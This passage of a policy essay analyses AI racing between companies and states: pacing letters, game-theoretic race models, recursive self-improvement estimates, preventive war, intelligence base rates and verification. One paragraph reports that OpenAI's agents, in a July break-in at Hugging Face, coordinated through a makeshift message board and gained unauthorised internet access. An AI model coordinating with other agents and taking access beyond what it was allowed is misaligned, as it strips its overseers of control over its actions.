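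A two-week pause also sets a company back only slightly, by about a sixth of one doubling in time horizon even at METR's fastest estimate of progress. A company's willingness to accept such a delay is very weak evidence about whether it would stop for a year while a rival kept going.

### The call for a common pace

Many people inside the companies think no company can accept a long delay by itself. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI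 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter starts from a forecast, stating that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that nobody can predict exactly how much this will speed up progress (reprinted and endorsed by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The signatories therefore ask for "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). People who disagree about dates can support this request, because the tools for buying time have to exist before anyone can use them. The request also commits the companies to very little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

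Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Some critics warned that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies from competition. Others repeated the older argument that a rival would press ahead anyway. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

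### Whether companies would slow down together

Statements by the companies' leaders suggest that their situation is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a January 2026 event where Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers didn't commit either of them to anything, but if both meant what they said, each would pause as long as the other did, and the problem is one of trust.

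In the *Racing to Ruin* model, two companies advance until each decides to stop permanently. Going further raises a company's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the added risk outweighs the added profit, because a company that stops there knows its rival will follow. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may keep going until there is a disaster. The same happens when neither has much trust that the other is rational enough to stop. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can do harm at first, because it gives each company a reason to wait until it has seen the other stop.

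The later model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets companies slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the best AI is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research without any government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends on what the companies expect of each other.

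Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 40 per cent a year if they raced and by 20 per cent if they kept pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk, they are jointly better off slowing down only when the rate of disaster is above 20 per cent a year. The threshold is so high because the companies in the model care only about their profits. Companies that also counted the harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower rate of disaster.

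Patience discourages racing here, because a patient company has more future profits to lose in a disaster that its own haste might cause. In the earlier illustration, patience made a declining state more likely to attack. The model also addresses the worry about protecting the leaders, since a company that is behind may race until it catches up while the leader waits. A real rule might not give newcomers that allowance.

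Both papers favour openness, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety once and can't react to each other afterwards. They can use information only to judge how close the race is. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's paper can respond when they see a rival slow down, and they find it harder to stay at a safe pace if each can build a hidden lead before releasing its models. METR's November report on Anthropic's faster progress might reassure rivals that outsiders can check on Anthropic, or convince them that they have to hurry.

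### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the difference between racing and following a common rule. The paper considers three companies moving from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Gan assumes that if they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, taking both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

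Gan asks how much one more month of delay has to reduce the danger before it is worth accepting. For a common rule, the answer is 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard. For a company in the race, it is 8.3 points, made up as follows:

- 0.25 points because later profits are worth less
- 0.5 points because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates
- 7.5 points because a delay makes it less likely to win the commercial prize

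The last figure depends on Gan's assumption about the strength of the contest, which is set so that racing companies put half their computing power into research. How much the contest matters also depends on which cause one removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65 per cent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent.

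Under the best common rule, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent. But the companies would put just 0.06 per cent of their computing power into capability research, nearly stopping it. A rule that allowed at most a year's delay is easier to imagine, and would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent.

A company that adopted the common pace alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way. It would also gain by speeding up again, so Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to achieve little unless it binds everyone. Complete openness would work just as well as a binding rule. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private. Foreign rivals could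 also read the results, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep a lead over China.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September, covers safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and does not commit the companies to any pace of development. Audits could still reduce the danger if they made companies put more resources into safety. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of every company's computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent. The chance would fall further, but the companies respond by moving computing power from customers to capability research, which speeds up their development of AI.

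## When capability arrives gradually and spreads

A company that cuts corners to beat a rival and a government that considers attacking a rival both expect second place to be much worse than first. That makes most sense if there is a moment in AI development after which the loser cannot recover. If AI instead improves a little every month and reaches everyone soon after it reaches the leader, a state could lose a lot of power and still never be better off fighting.

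### A loss that takes years

In the earlier illustration, the value of fighting dropped from 0.4 of the stake to nothing on a single date. Now suppose this value, w, falls by the same amount, f, every year until it reaches zero. The most the rising side can concede this year is the whole stake for the year. Next year the declining side will settle for a deal worth w − f. Fighting now beats every possible deal if

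f > (1 − d) × (1 − w) / d

With d at 0.9 and w at 0.4, the limit is about 0.067 a year. The table shows a total loss of 0.4 spread over different periods. The last column gives the share of the stake the rising side would have to concede in the first year to prevent an attack. A share above 1 is impossible to concede.

| Loss takes | Fall each year | Share to concede in the first year |
|---|---|---|
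| 1 year | 0.4 | 4.00 |
| 2 years | 0.2 | 2.20 |
| 4 years | 0.1 | 1.30 |
| 6 years | 0.067 | 1.00 |
| 10 years | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 20 years | 0.02 | 0.58 |

A loss of 0.4 in one year leaves no deal that can prevent war, but a deal is always possible when the same loss is spread over ten years. The largest yearly loss that still allows a deal rises as the declining side weakens, because that side has less to gain from fighting. A steady decline that causes no war at the start will therefore not cause one later. The declining side's share still falls from 0.76 to 0.40 over the ten years, and after that it gets nothing, just as it would after a sudden loss.

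The 17 per cent hazard in the illustration is equivalent to the same limit, since a 17 per cent chance of losing 0.4 is an expected fall of 0.067. A step is dangerous because it puts the whole loss in a single year, whether or not that year is known. How slow a decline has to be depends on patience. If d is 0.95, the loss has to be spread over almost 13 years. The decline also has to be fairly even, because a loss of 0.3 in one year would rule out every deal that year, even if the losses in other years were small.

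A temporary loss is easier to accept. If the weaker side will catch up in four months, it loses at most a third of one year's stake by waiting, whereas in the illustration it loses two years' worth by going to war. This holds unless the leader can use those months to make its advantage permanent.

### The argument that AI has no such step

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the world about as slowly as electricity and computers did. They apply the argument to AGI in "AGI is not a milestone," written for AI Snake Oil in 2025 after OpenAI released its o3 model. They say the atomic bomb was a milestone because nobody could doubt that it had worked and because it immediately affected the war, and they expect neither to be true of AGI. In their view, no particular test score will mark AGI's arrival, and a company's claim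 to have built it would give governments no basis for action.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that a technology changes an economy only when people adopt it. Firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies. So they think the contest between the United States and China depends less on who builds AGI first than on who uses AI better. They think the real American advantage is in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training, none of which China could match quickly.

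They also distinguish what a system can do (its capability) from what people allow it to do (its power). On this view, no level of capability takes control away from people, because they can still insist on supervising the system. The July break-in at Hugging Face counts against this, because OpenAI's agents ended up with more power than the company had decided to give them. They coordinated through a makeshift message board and gained internet access that nobody had authorised.

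States face a similar gap between capability and power. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over what people around the world read and see, new military capabilities, a loss of control over the AI, and the political effects that follow. A state would gain from AGI only if it could do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

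Firms have been slow to benefit from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

Capability has risen faster than that, but fairly smoothly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. The best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, with no sudden jump. A smooth rise can still be fast, and nobody knows how many points a state can fall behind before its military position suffers, so we can't tell from the index whether a real decline would be above or below the limit in the illustration.

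Slow adoption by firms is also weak evidence that armed forces and intelligence agencies will adopt AI slowly. An agency that wants to break into foreign networks can start using a new model within days.

### How spread shortens a lead

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any country can keep a lead for long, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and secrets do not last at that scale. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to 12 months behind American ones. A year later, The Cipher Brief put the gap at two to three months. Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and nobody can recall.

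Suppose open-weight models are about four months behind the best private ones. A strike that destroyed the leading laboratory would then delay the capability by about four months. In the earlier calculation, a war had to gain almost four years to justify the losses it caused. With the same 0.6 chance of success, a four-month delay is worth only about 0.2 of a year's stake, which is too little to justify even sabotage, with its smaller loss of half a year's stake.

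An attacker in second place could use the delay to take the lead, but if leads last only four months, the attacker's lead will also be short.

Using a model on a large scale requires many chips as well as access to the model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers once AI reaches that level, assuming today's running costs. A country that downloaded the same model but had few chips could run far fewer copies, so the spread of models weakens the case for a lasting advantage much more if chips spread too.

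### AI research that speeds itself up

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's effects might arrive suddenly after all if AI speeds up AI research without limit. They want an early-warning system for this, which they say could happen before AGI or long after.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how close it is. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no increase in human staff or computing power. This happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

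- how fast algorithms improve compared with the growth in research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so this is about 1.
- how many points AI gains on Epoch's index as algorithms become more efficient. The estimate is 6.5, which means that doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. Nobody has measured this directly.

The third number therefore has to be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point has to make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

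A rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

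Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. However, 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they expect the newest points to be worth more than the early ones. The current figure could therefore be much closer to the threshold than the average.

Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. The paper has more than 20 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It cites estimates that once AI does all the research, the effective workforce would grow faster than ideas became harder to find. If so, and if nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months.

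Several things could slow or prevent this. Testing an idea takes computing power, and the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, though nobody knows whether they do. Training a model can also take three months or more, however good the researchers are. Politics may slow progress too. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

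Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic says that AI did 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, but it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much computing power OpenAI is willing to devote to AI labour, but not how much research it gets in return. In a METR survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below a fourfold gain at Anthropic.

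In November, after both papers had come out, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This makes the sceptical case harder to defend, but a company that keeps adding chips and staff could double its pace without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining.

If progress speeds up, a short lag can mean a large gap in capability. At ten times today's pace, a rival four months behind would lack advances that now take more than three years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore expects self-improvement to make it more likely that one winner takes everything. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without shooting up towards infinity, since that would require each generation of AI to take less and less time to build. This distinction matters less for the risk of war, because a declining state has reason to fight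 if it loses enough power within a year or so, and much slower growth could cause that.

### Advantages that build up slowly

A lead can also become permanent without a sudden jump in capability. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies in which the leader's extra income pays for more hardware, the hardware lets it use more AI, and that use improves the technology. If this process is stronger than the forces that help the follower catch up, the gap keeps growing.

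In about half of 4,000 simulations, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Self-improving AI was present in 96 per cent of these cases, but in the rest the gap grew mainly through investment in hardware. The percentages come from a deliberately wide range of assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and always does what its owners want.

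Sytsma then lets the follower respond once the leader is five times as rich. A strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevents the hundredfold gap in about 12 per cent of the cases with self-improving AI and 93 per cent of those without it. Starting earlier raises the 12 per cent to about 25 per cent. A weak early response is often more effective than a strong late one. In practice, a follower may have few restrictions to impose, though China can restrict exports of gallium and germanium.

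A gradual loss can still be a reason to act early, but in the illustration it doesn't justify a war that destroys a fifth of the stake every year. Export controls and domestic investment sacrifice much less, so a slow, self-reinforcing decline may justify them.

### Which dangers have a threshold

Whether AI brings a sudden step also depends on the danger. The danger from cyber attacks seems to grow gradually, because models complete longer and harder attacks as they improve. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels are thresholds that the company has set along the way. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so Chan and colleagues think that defence could keep pace with attack. They also say that a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, but it would have to do so before its rivals caught up. For most governments, this is a better reason to repair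 their own computers quickly than to attack a rival's data centre.

Biological weapons have something closer to a threshold. If AI enabled a small group to make a weapon that had previously required a state laboratory, one such group could cause a catastrophe. AI may still approach that point gradually, with each model removing a few more obstacles. Defence is also slower than attack, because even if AI speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. This is a strong reason to prepare early but a weak reason to attack a rival state, since that state has just as much to fear from the group.

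Automated research is the best candidate for a real step between states, but it may have no visible date. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects no single recognisable event and suggests that in some sense the automation is already happening, mostly out of public view. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In its model, the point at which progress starts to amplify itself depends on how strongly AI helps research and how quickly research gets harder, so it need not come at any particular level of capability. Progress could pass that point before anyone saw it speed up, and later fall back below it as research became harder. A leader who waited for AGI could therefore miss it.

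Military use of AI mostly grows gradually, because armed forces have to buy new systems, test them and train people to use them. A few weapons could be exceptions. The submarine-finding sensors in OpenAI's example would change capability suddenly, but a rival would have years to respond before they arrived. Most military AI has no separate programme that a rival could watch or strike. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical.

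These dangers may also arrive at different times. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first in areas where AI can check its own work quickly, such as software and mathematics, and to be slower in messier areas. An advance in AI research would then not immediately increase military power, and the follower would have some time to catch up or negotiate. But the follower's leaders would have to believe they had that time, and Chan and colleagues warn that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could prompt rivals to threaten or take "preemptive action".

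### Acting against spread

As AI spreads, governments have less reason to attack a single rival and more reason to keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) counts the growing number of people and groups with access to powerful AI among the main dangers, even on the view that AI is a normal technology. A government that expects no sudden jump in capability can therefore still want to act early. Missile strikes would be less useful, though, because a terrorist group with a downloaded model may have no facility to target.

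The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying broad access to abilities that favour attackers, and improving defences in the meantime. The lag between private and open-weight models gives an unusually good estimate of how long defenders have. If testers find a dangerous ability in the leading private model, and the lag is four months, a government can expect anyone to have that ability about four months later. It can make this estimate without predicting AGI or extending a trend very far. But if defenders repair a tenth of the remaining software flaws each month, as in the earlier example, they will have fixed only about a third of the flaws by then.

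The United States and China both have reason to slow the spread. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or special hardware that make military AI recognisable. Companies might join to avoid losing access to profitable markets. But other countries could reasonably suspect the members of keeping a useful technology for themselves. The nuclear record is not very encouraging either, since the United States tried and failed to get Soviet help against China's nuclear weapons program.

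Slowing the spread of ideas between organisations might also help to prevent a sudden jump in capability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share improvements, AI research as a whole can start to amplify itself even if no single organisation could do so alone. Sharing would keep any one organisation from getting far ahead, but could make all of them move faster.

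Any attempt to limit the spread would again involve the rivalry between the United States and China, because some developers releasing open models are Chinese. CNAS (2026) already treats regulating increasingly capable Chinese open-source models as a question for American policy. Beijing might see limits on those models as one more attempt to hold China back, even if Washington's main fear was terrorism.

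## What a rival can observe, and how often it would be wrong

Stopping a rival, or keeping a capability from spreading, depends on knowing who has which capabilities. Outsiders can see a good deal of the equipment that AI developers use, but much less of what they achieve with it. A government therefore has to judge capability from indirect signs, and it may act against a rival that is nowhere near a dangerous capability or miss one that is close.

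### What outsiders can and cannot see

Sarah Kreps's chapter in Kreps and colleagues contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are physical objects that a rival can count. AI progress lies mostly in data, private code and computing clusters, and a developer can copy code, hide it or show only part of it. The table lists the main signs a foreign government could follow.

| Sign | What it can show | What it leaves open |
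|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | How much computing power a country could have | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and what any of them are for |
| Data centres and their power use | Where large-scale computing happens, and roughly how much | Whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers |
| Released models | The least that a developer can do | How far its unreleased models are ahead |
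| Hiring and published research | Which problems a developer cares about | Whether the work succeeded |
| Espionage | Plans, code and internal test results | Whether the information is complete, current or planted |

Algorithmic advances are the hardest to see, because a better training method needs no new building and may fit in a few lines of code. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an analyst who counted a rival's chips perfectly but misjudged its algorithms by one year would get its effective computing power wrong by a factor of three. An error of two years would put the estimate off by a factor of nine.

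The purpose of a training run is almost as hard to establish. The same chips, drawing the same power for the same three months, could produce a better customer-service assistant or a model that speeds up AI research. Even the developer often does not know what a model can do until after testing it.

Experts disagree about how much a rival would notice. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that breakthroughs towards AGI will be fairly visible, because private companies lead the work and have commercial reasons to publicise it. Mueller, in the same volume, expects that outsiders will struggle to anticipate or monitor the rate of progress precisely. METR's study of Anthropic supports both views in part, because its headline finding became public but much of the evidence behind it did not.

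### One model, two scores

Even a released model does not have one fixed level of capability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with one set of supporting software than with another.

Suppose a rival's model solves 60 per cent of a test's problems with neutral software and nearly all of them with its developer's own. Neutral software may be fairer for comparing models, but a government assessing a threat needs to know what the rival could do with its best software. If its analysts used only neutral software, they would underestimate the model.

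Estimates of a model's ability can also be too low. A rival that wrote better supporting software could get better results from a downloaded model than its developer reported, and a spy who stole a model without its software might underrate it. METR also has difficulty finding tasks hard enough for the best models.

### How often a warning would be wrong

Even a fairly good warning sign can mislead if what it points to is rare. In an invented example, 10 per cent of rivals are near a dangerous threshold. A sign such as a sudden jump in power use at a large data centre appears for 80 per cent of the rivals that are near the threshold and 20 per cent of those that are not.

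Out of 100 rivals, 10 are near the threshold, and 8 of them show the sign. Of the 90 that are not near, 18 show it too. So 26 rivals show the sign but only 8 of them are near, which means a rival that shows it has about a 31 per cent chance of being near. A leader who remembered that the sign "catches 80 per cent of cases" might think the chance was much higher.

In this example, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more true cases. If analysts caught 99 per cent of true cases instead of 80, a warning would mean a 35 per cent chance that the rival was near. If they instead cut false alarms from 20 to 5 per cent, it would mean a 64 per cent chance. The starting estimate matters just as much. With the original error rates, a leader who thought that 2 per cent of rivals were near should put the chance at about 8 per cent after a warning, while one who thought that half were near should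 put it at 80. Two governments with different AI timelines could therefore see the same satellite photograph and reasonably disagree about what to do.

A second warning would raise the chance from 31 to 64 per cent, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's, and often they are not. A rise in power use, a burst of hiring and a large chip order may all come from one decision to expand a commercial service, so an agency that counted them as three separate warnings would be far too confident.

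A warning can be dangerous even when it is unconvincing. In the earlier illustration of a declining state, fighting was better than waiting another year if the annual hazard was above about 17 per cent. If "near" means that the capability will arrive within a year, the warning raises the hazard from 10 to 31 per cent. A leader who followed the illustration would then attack, knowing that the warning was more likely to be false than true.

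### Whether sabotage can deter what nobody can see

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends heavily on states being able to observe their rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, predict that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". This assumes that states can tell which projects are threatening.

Oscar Delaney's analysis for IAPS raises doubts about this. He thinks even the most natural line to draw, the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development, is fuzzy and continuous. The threat of sabotage may also make a project harder to see. He writes that if American leaders expected China to attack and expected to back down afterwards, their best strategy might be not to race "(visibly)", which leaves open a secret race.

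Delaney gives several replies, some drawn from a response to critics by Hendrycks and his colleague Khoja. One is that American companies' security is probably too weak to stop China from following their technical work. Another is that an attacker can show what it won't tolerate by escalating gradually. China would probably start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, so Washington would learn that it had gone too far while there was still time to negotiate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to let rivals see inside their data centres, which would deal with the problem directly if states agreed.

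Gradual escalation reduces the harm from a false alarm, since a company can recover from a mistaken hack much more easily than from a missile strike. But an attacker is also tempted to act on weaker evidence when a mistake would do less harm. If each target had a 31 per cent chance of being near the threshold, more than two attacks in three would hit a project that was not. The victim would probably tighten security, which would make the attacker's next estimate less accurate.

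### Acting on poor intelligence

The bargaining model in the earlier sections assumed that both sides know when one of them is growing stronger. Debs and Monteiro (2014) drop that assumption in *Known Unknowns*. They point out that most large, rapid power shifts come from a decision to invest in military strength, and that a rival may not detect the investment.

If the rival can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the investing state knows it would be attacked before the investment paid off and so does not begin. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of any investment. Debs and Monteiro use this argument to explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq without relying on misperception or irrational leaders.

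In their study of preventive war over AGI, Burdette and Demelash cite two models by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe of weapons whose arrival is uncertain. One of them, *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), covers a new technology that may reach one side before the other. When one side already has it, war is more likely if the other is likely to get it too and the resulting shift in power would be large and lasting. When neither has it, war is more likely if one side has the better chance of getting it first, and if both expect a war once somebody does. The second case is closer to the AGI race, and it implies that China and the United States have less reason to fight if they think they are equally likely to get AGI first.

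Their later paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), models a state's weapons programme that another state observes imperfectly over time. The observer's estimate of progress depends on how long the programme may have been running as well as on any new evidence. A lack of new evidence is therefore not always reassuring, because a programme that may have started four years ago is more likely to be nearly finished than one that may have started last year. The observer is most tempted to attack when it believes the programme is close to success, and it may form that belief well before or after the programme reaches that point.

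*Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) also considers how intelligence affects the state being watched. Both sides adapt to the quality of the intelligence, so the share of rivals building a weapon is no longer a fixed number such as 10 per cent.

A much simpler game than theirs, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. A rival decides whether to build a weapon in secret. It gains 1 if it builds and is not attacked, and loses 3 if it is attacked, whether or not it was building. The observer sees the same warning sign as before and considers an attack worthwhile only if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be building.

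In equilibrium, the rival builds just often enough that a warning leaves the observer undecided about attacking, and the observer attacks after just enough warnings to leave the rival undecided about building. If the rival always built, the observer would attack after every warning. If the observer could rely on the rival never to build, it would ignore warnings, and the rival could then build safely.

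| True cases detected / false alarms | Attack worthwhile above | How often the rival builds | How often the observer attacks | Share of attacks that hit a rival that is not building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 50% | 20% | 12% | 50% |
| 95% / 5% | 50% | 5% | 3% | 50% |
| 80% / 20% | 20% | 6% | 9% | 80% |

In the second row, better intelligence makes both building and attacks much rarer. But half of the attacks are still mistakes, because the rival builds so rarely that even a good warning is doubtful. In the third row, attacking is easier or more effective, so the observer will attack on weaker evidence. The rival builds less often than in the first row, yet four in five attacks are mistakes. An easy-to-use cyber weapon could have this effect on the AI race.

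In both Debs and Monteiro's model and the simple game, a state that fears an attack can choose not to build the weapon. This fits AI less well, because AI companies buy chips and train larger models for commercial reasons, and would do so even if no government wanted a military advantage. Companies that held back would lose ordinary business, and an observer might not be able to tell that they were holding back.

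### Whether uncertainty provokes or restrains

Kreps thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. If a state cannot tell whether its rival's new capability is for attack or defence, it assumes the worst and builds up its own capabilities. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

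She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so this uncertain period could be very long. A faster race would shorten it, provided governments and competing companies could follow test results, the scale of training runs and the use of computing power, even without seeing each other's code. She also hopes AGI itself would help by simulating how a crisis might unfold and giving rivals similar forecasts of the consequences.

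The false-alarm example supports part of this, because a shorter wait gives leaders fewer opportunities to make a mistake. If a rival that is not near the threshold still sets off a warning in one year out of five, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49 per cent over three years and 99 per cent over 20.

But speed is separate from visibility and has its own drawback. A loss of power that leaves room for a deal if it takes ten years may leave none if it takes one. Hurrying would therefore reduce the number of false alarms but give leaders more reason to act on each one. The volume's editors also ask whether competition would make companies less open. If it did, a faster race would not be the transparent one Kreps wants. There is even less reason to hope that AGI will prevent misunderstandings. Mueller thinks decisions to go to war are likely to be among the hardest things for AGI to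 predict, because they involve so many factors and there are so few past cases to learn from.

According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of Mueller's paper on the subject, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong. It might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

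Which of these effects occurs depends partly on what the leader first believed. In the earlier example, giving equal weight to forecasts of 3 and 33 per cent produced a hazard of 18 per cent. That doubt would alarm a leader who had been sure of 3 per cent and calm one who had been sure of 33.

The effect of uncertainty also depends on what leaders are uncertain about. Waiting can look dangerous when they don't know how far a rival has progressed, but attacking looks worse when they doubt it would work, as it did when American officials could not be sure they had found every Chinese nuclear plant. A leader who can act secretly and at little risk has less reason to be deterred by doubts about success than one considering missile strikes.

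Finally, uncertainty restrains leaders more when they expect to learn something soon. After one warning in the example, a leader could wait three months for a second, independent sign. There is a 62 per cent chance that it will not appear, which would lower the estimated chance that the rival is near from 31 to 10 per cent. If a rival that is near is equally likely to reach the capability at any point in the year, the overall risk that it does so during the wait is about 8 per cent, so waiting looks sensible unless the loss would be enormous. If the capability could arrive within weeks, the second sign might come too late, and the same uncertainty would be a reason to act at once.

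Nobody knows which effect would be stronger in a real AI crisis. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger worries about "self-induced fears about the consequences of AGI", because competition based on expectations leaves so much room for misunderstanding. Such fears are hard to settle with intelligence about the rival, because they concern what the technology would do rather than who has it.

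### What monitoring could show

Verification means checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement. For AI, most proposals start with computing power, because chips and power supplies are the parts of the industry that most resemble a nuclear plant. Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. She thinks these methods could show how much development is under way without intrusive inspections.

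If two countries agreed to register their advanced chips and admit inspectors to large data centres, each could learn roughly how much computing power the other had and whether a cluster had been running at full capacity for months. They could then verify a limit on the size of data centres, and perhaps one on the largest training runs. Inspectors would miss any unregistered chips, and they would not learn whether the other country had found a better algorithm. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit on computing power would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep capability constant.

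A government must be able to monitor its own AI industry before it can show other countries what that industry is doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* examines this with a two-stage model. Each state first decides how much to oversee its own AI companies beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. The states then repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. Without domestic oversight, neither state can credibly promise restraint, even if both want it.

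This makes chip registries, licences, audits and incident reports useful for foreign policy as well as domestic safety. In the model, whichever state finds openness more burdensome determines whether restraint is possible, so one recommendation is that a state should consider helping its rival build the capacity for oversight. Restraint can also fail simply because one side doubts that the other will allow inspection.

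In the model, even without inspectors, a state has some reason not to cheat if it expects to share in a catastrophe caused by its own haste. But a state that cheats because it wants to be first will stop only if it expects to be caught and punished, and that threat weakens as AGI gets closer. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project, a three-year project has about a 2 per cent chance of escaping notice, while a three-month project has a 73 per cent chance. Close to AGI, the only penalties still worth fearing are those that would apply afterwards, and RAND recommends designing them well before then.

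### Why inspectors might not know what they were looking at

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that inspections of AI models could work. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost the same and are so widespread that inspecting one exposes secrets about the other.

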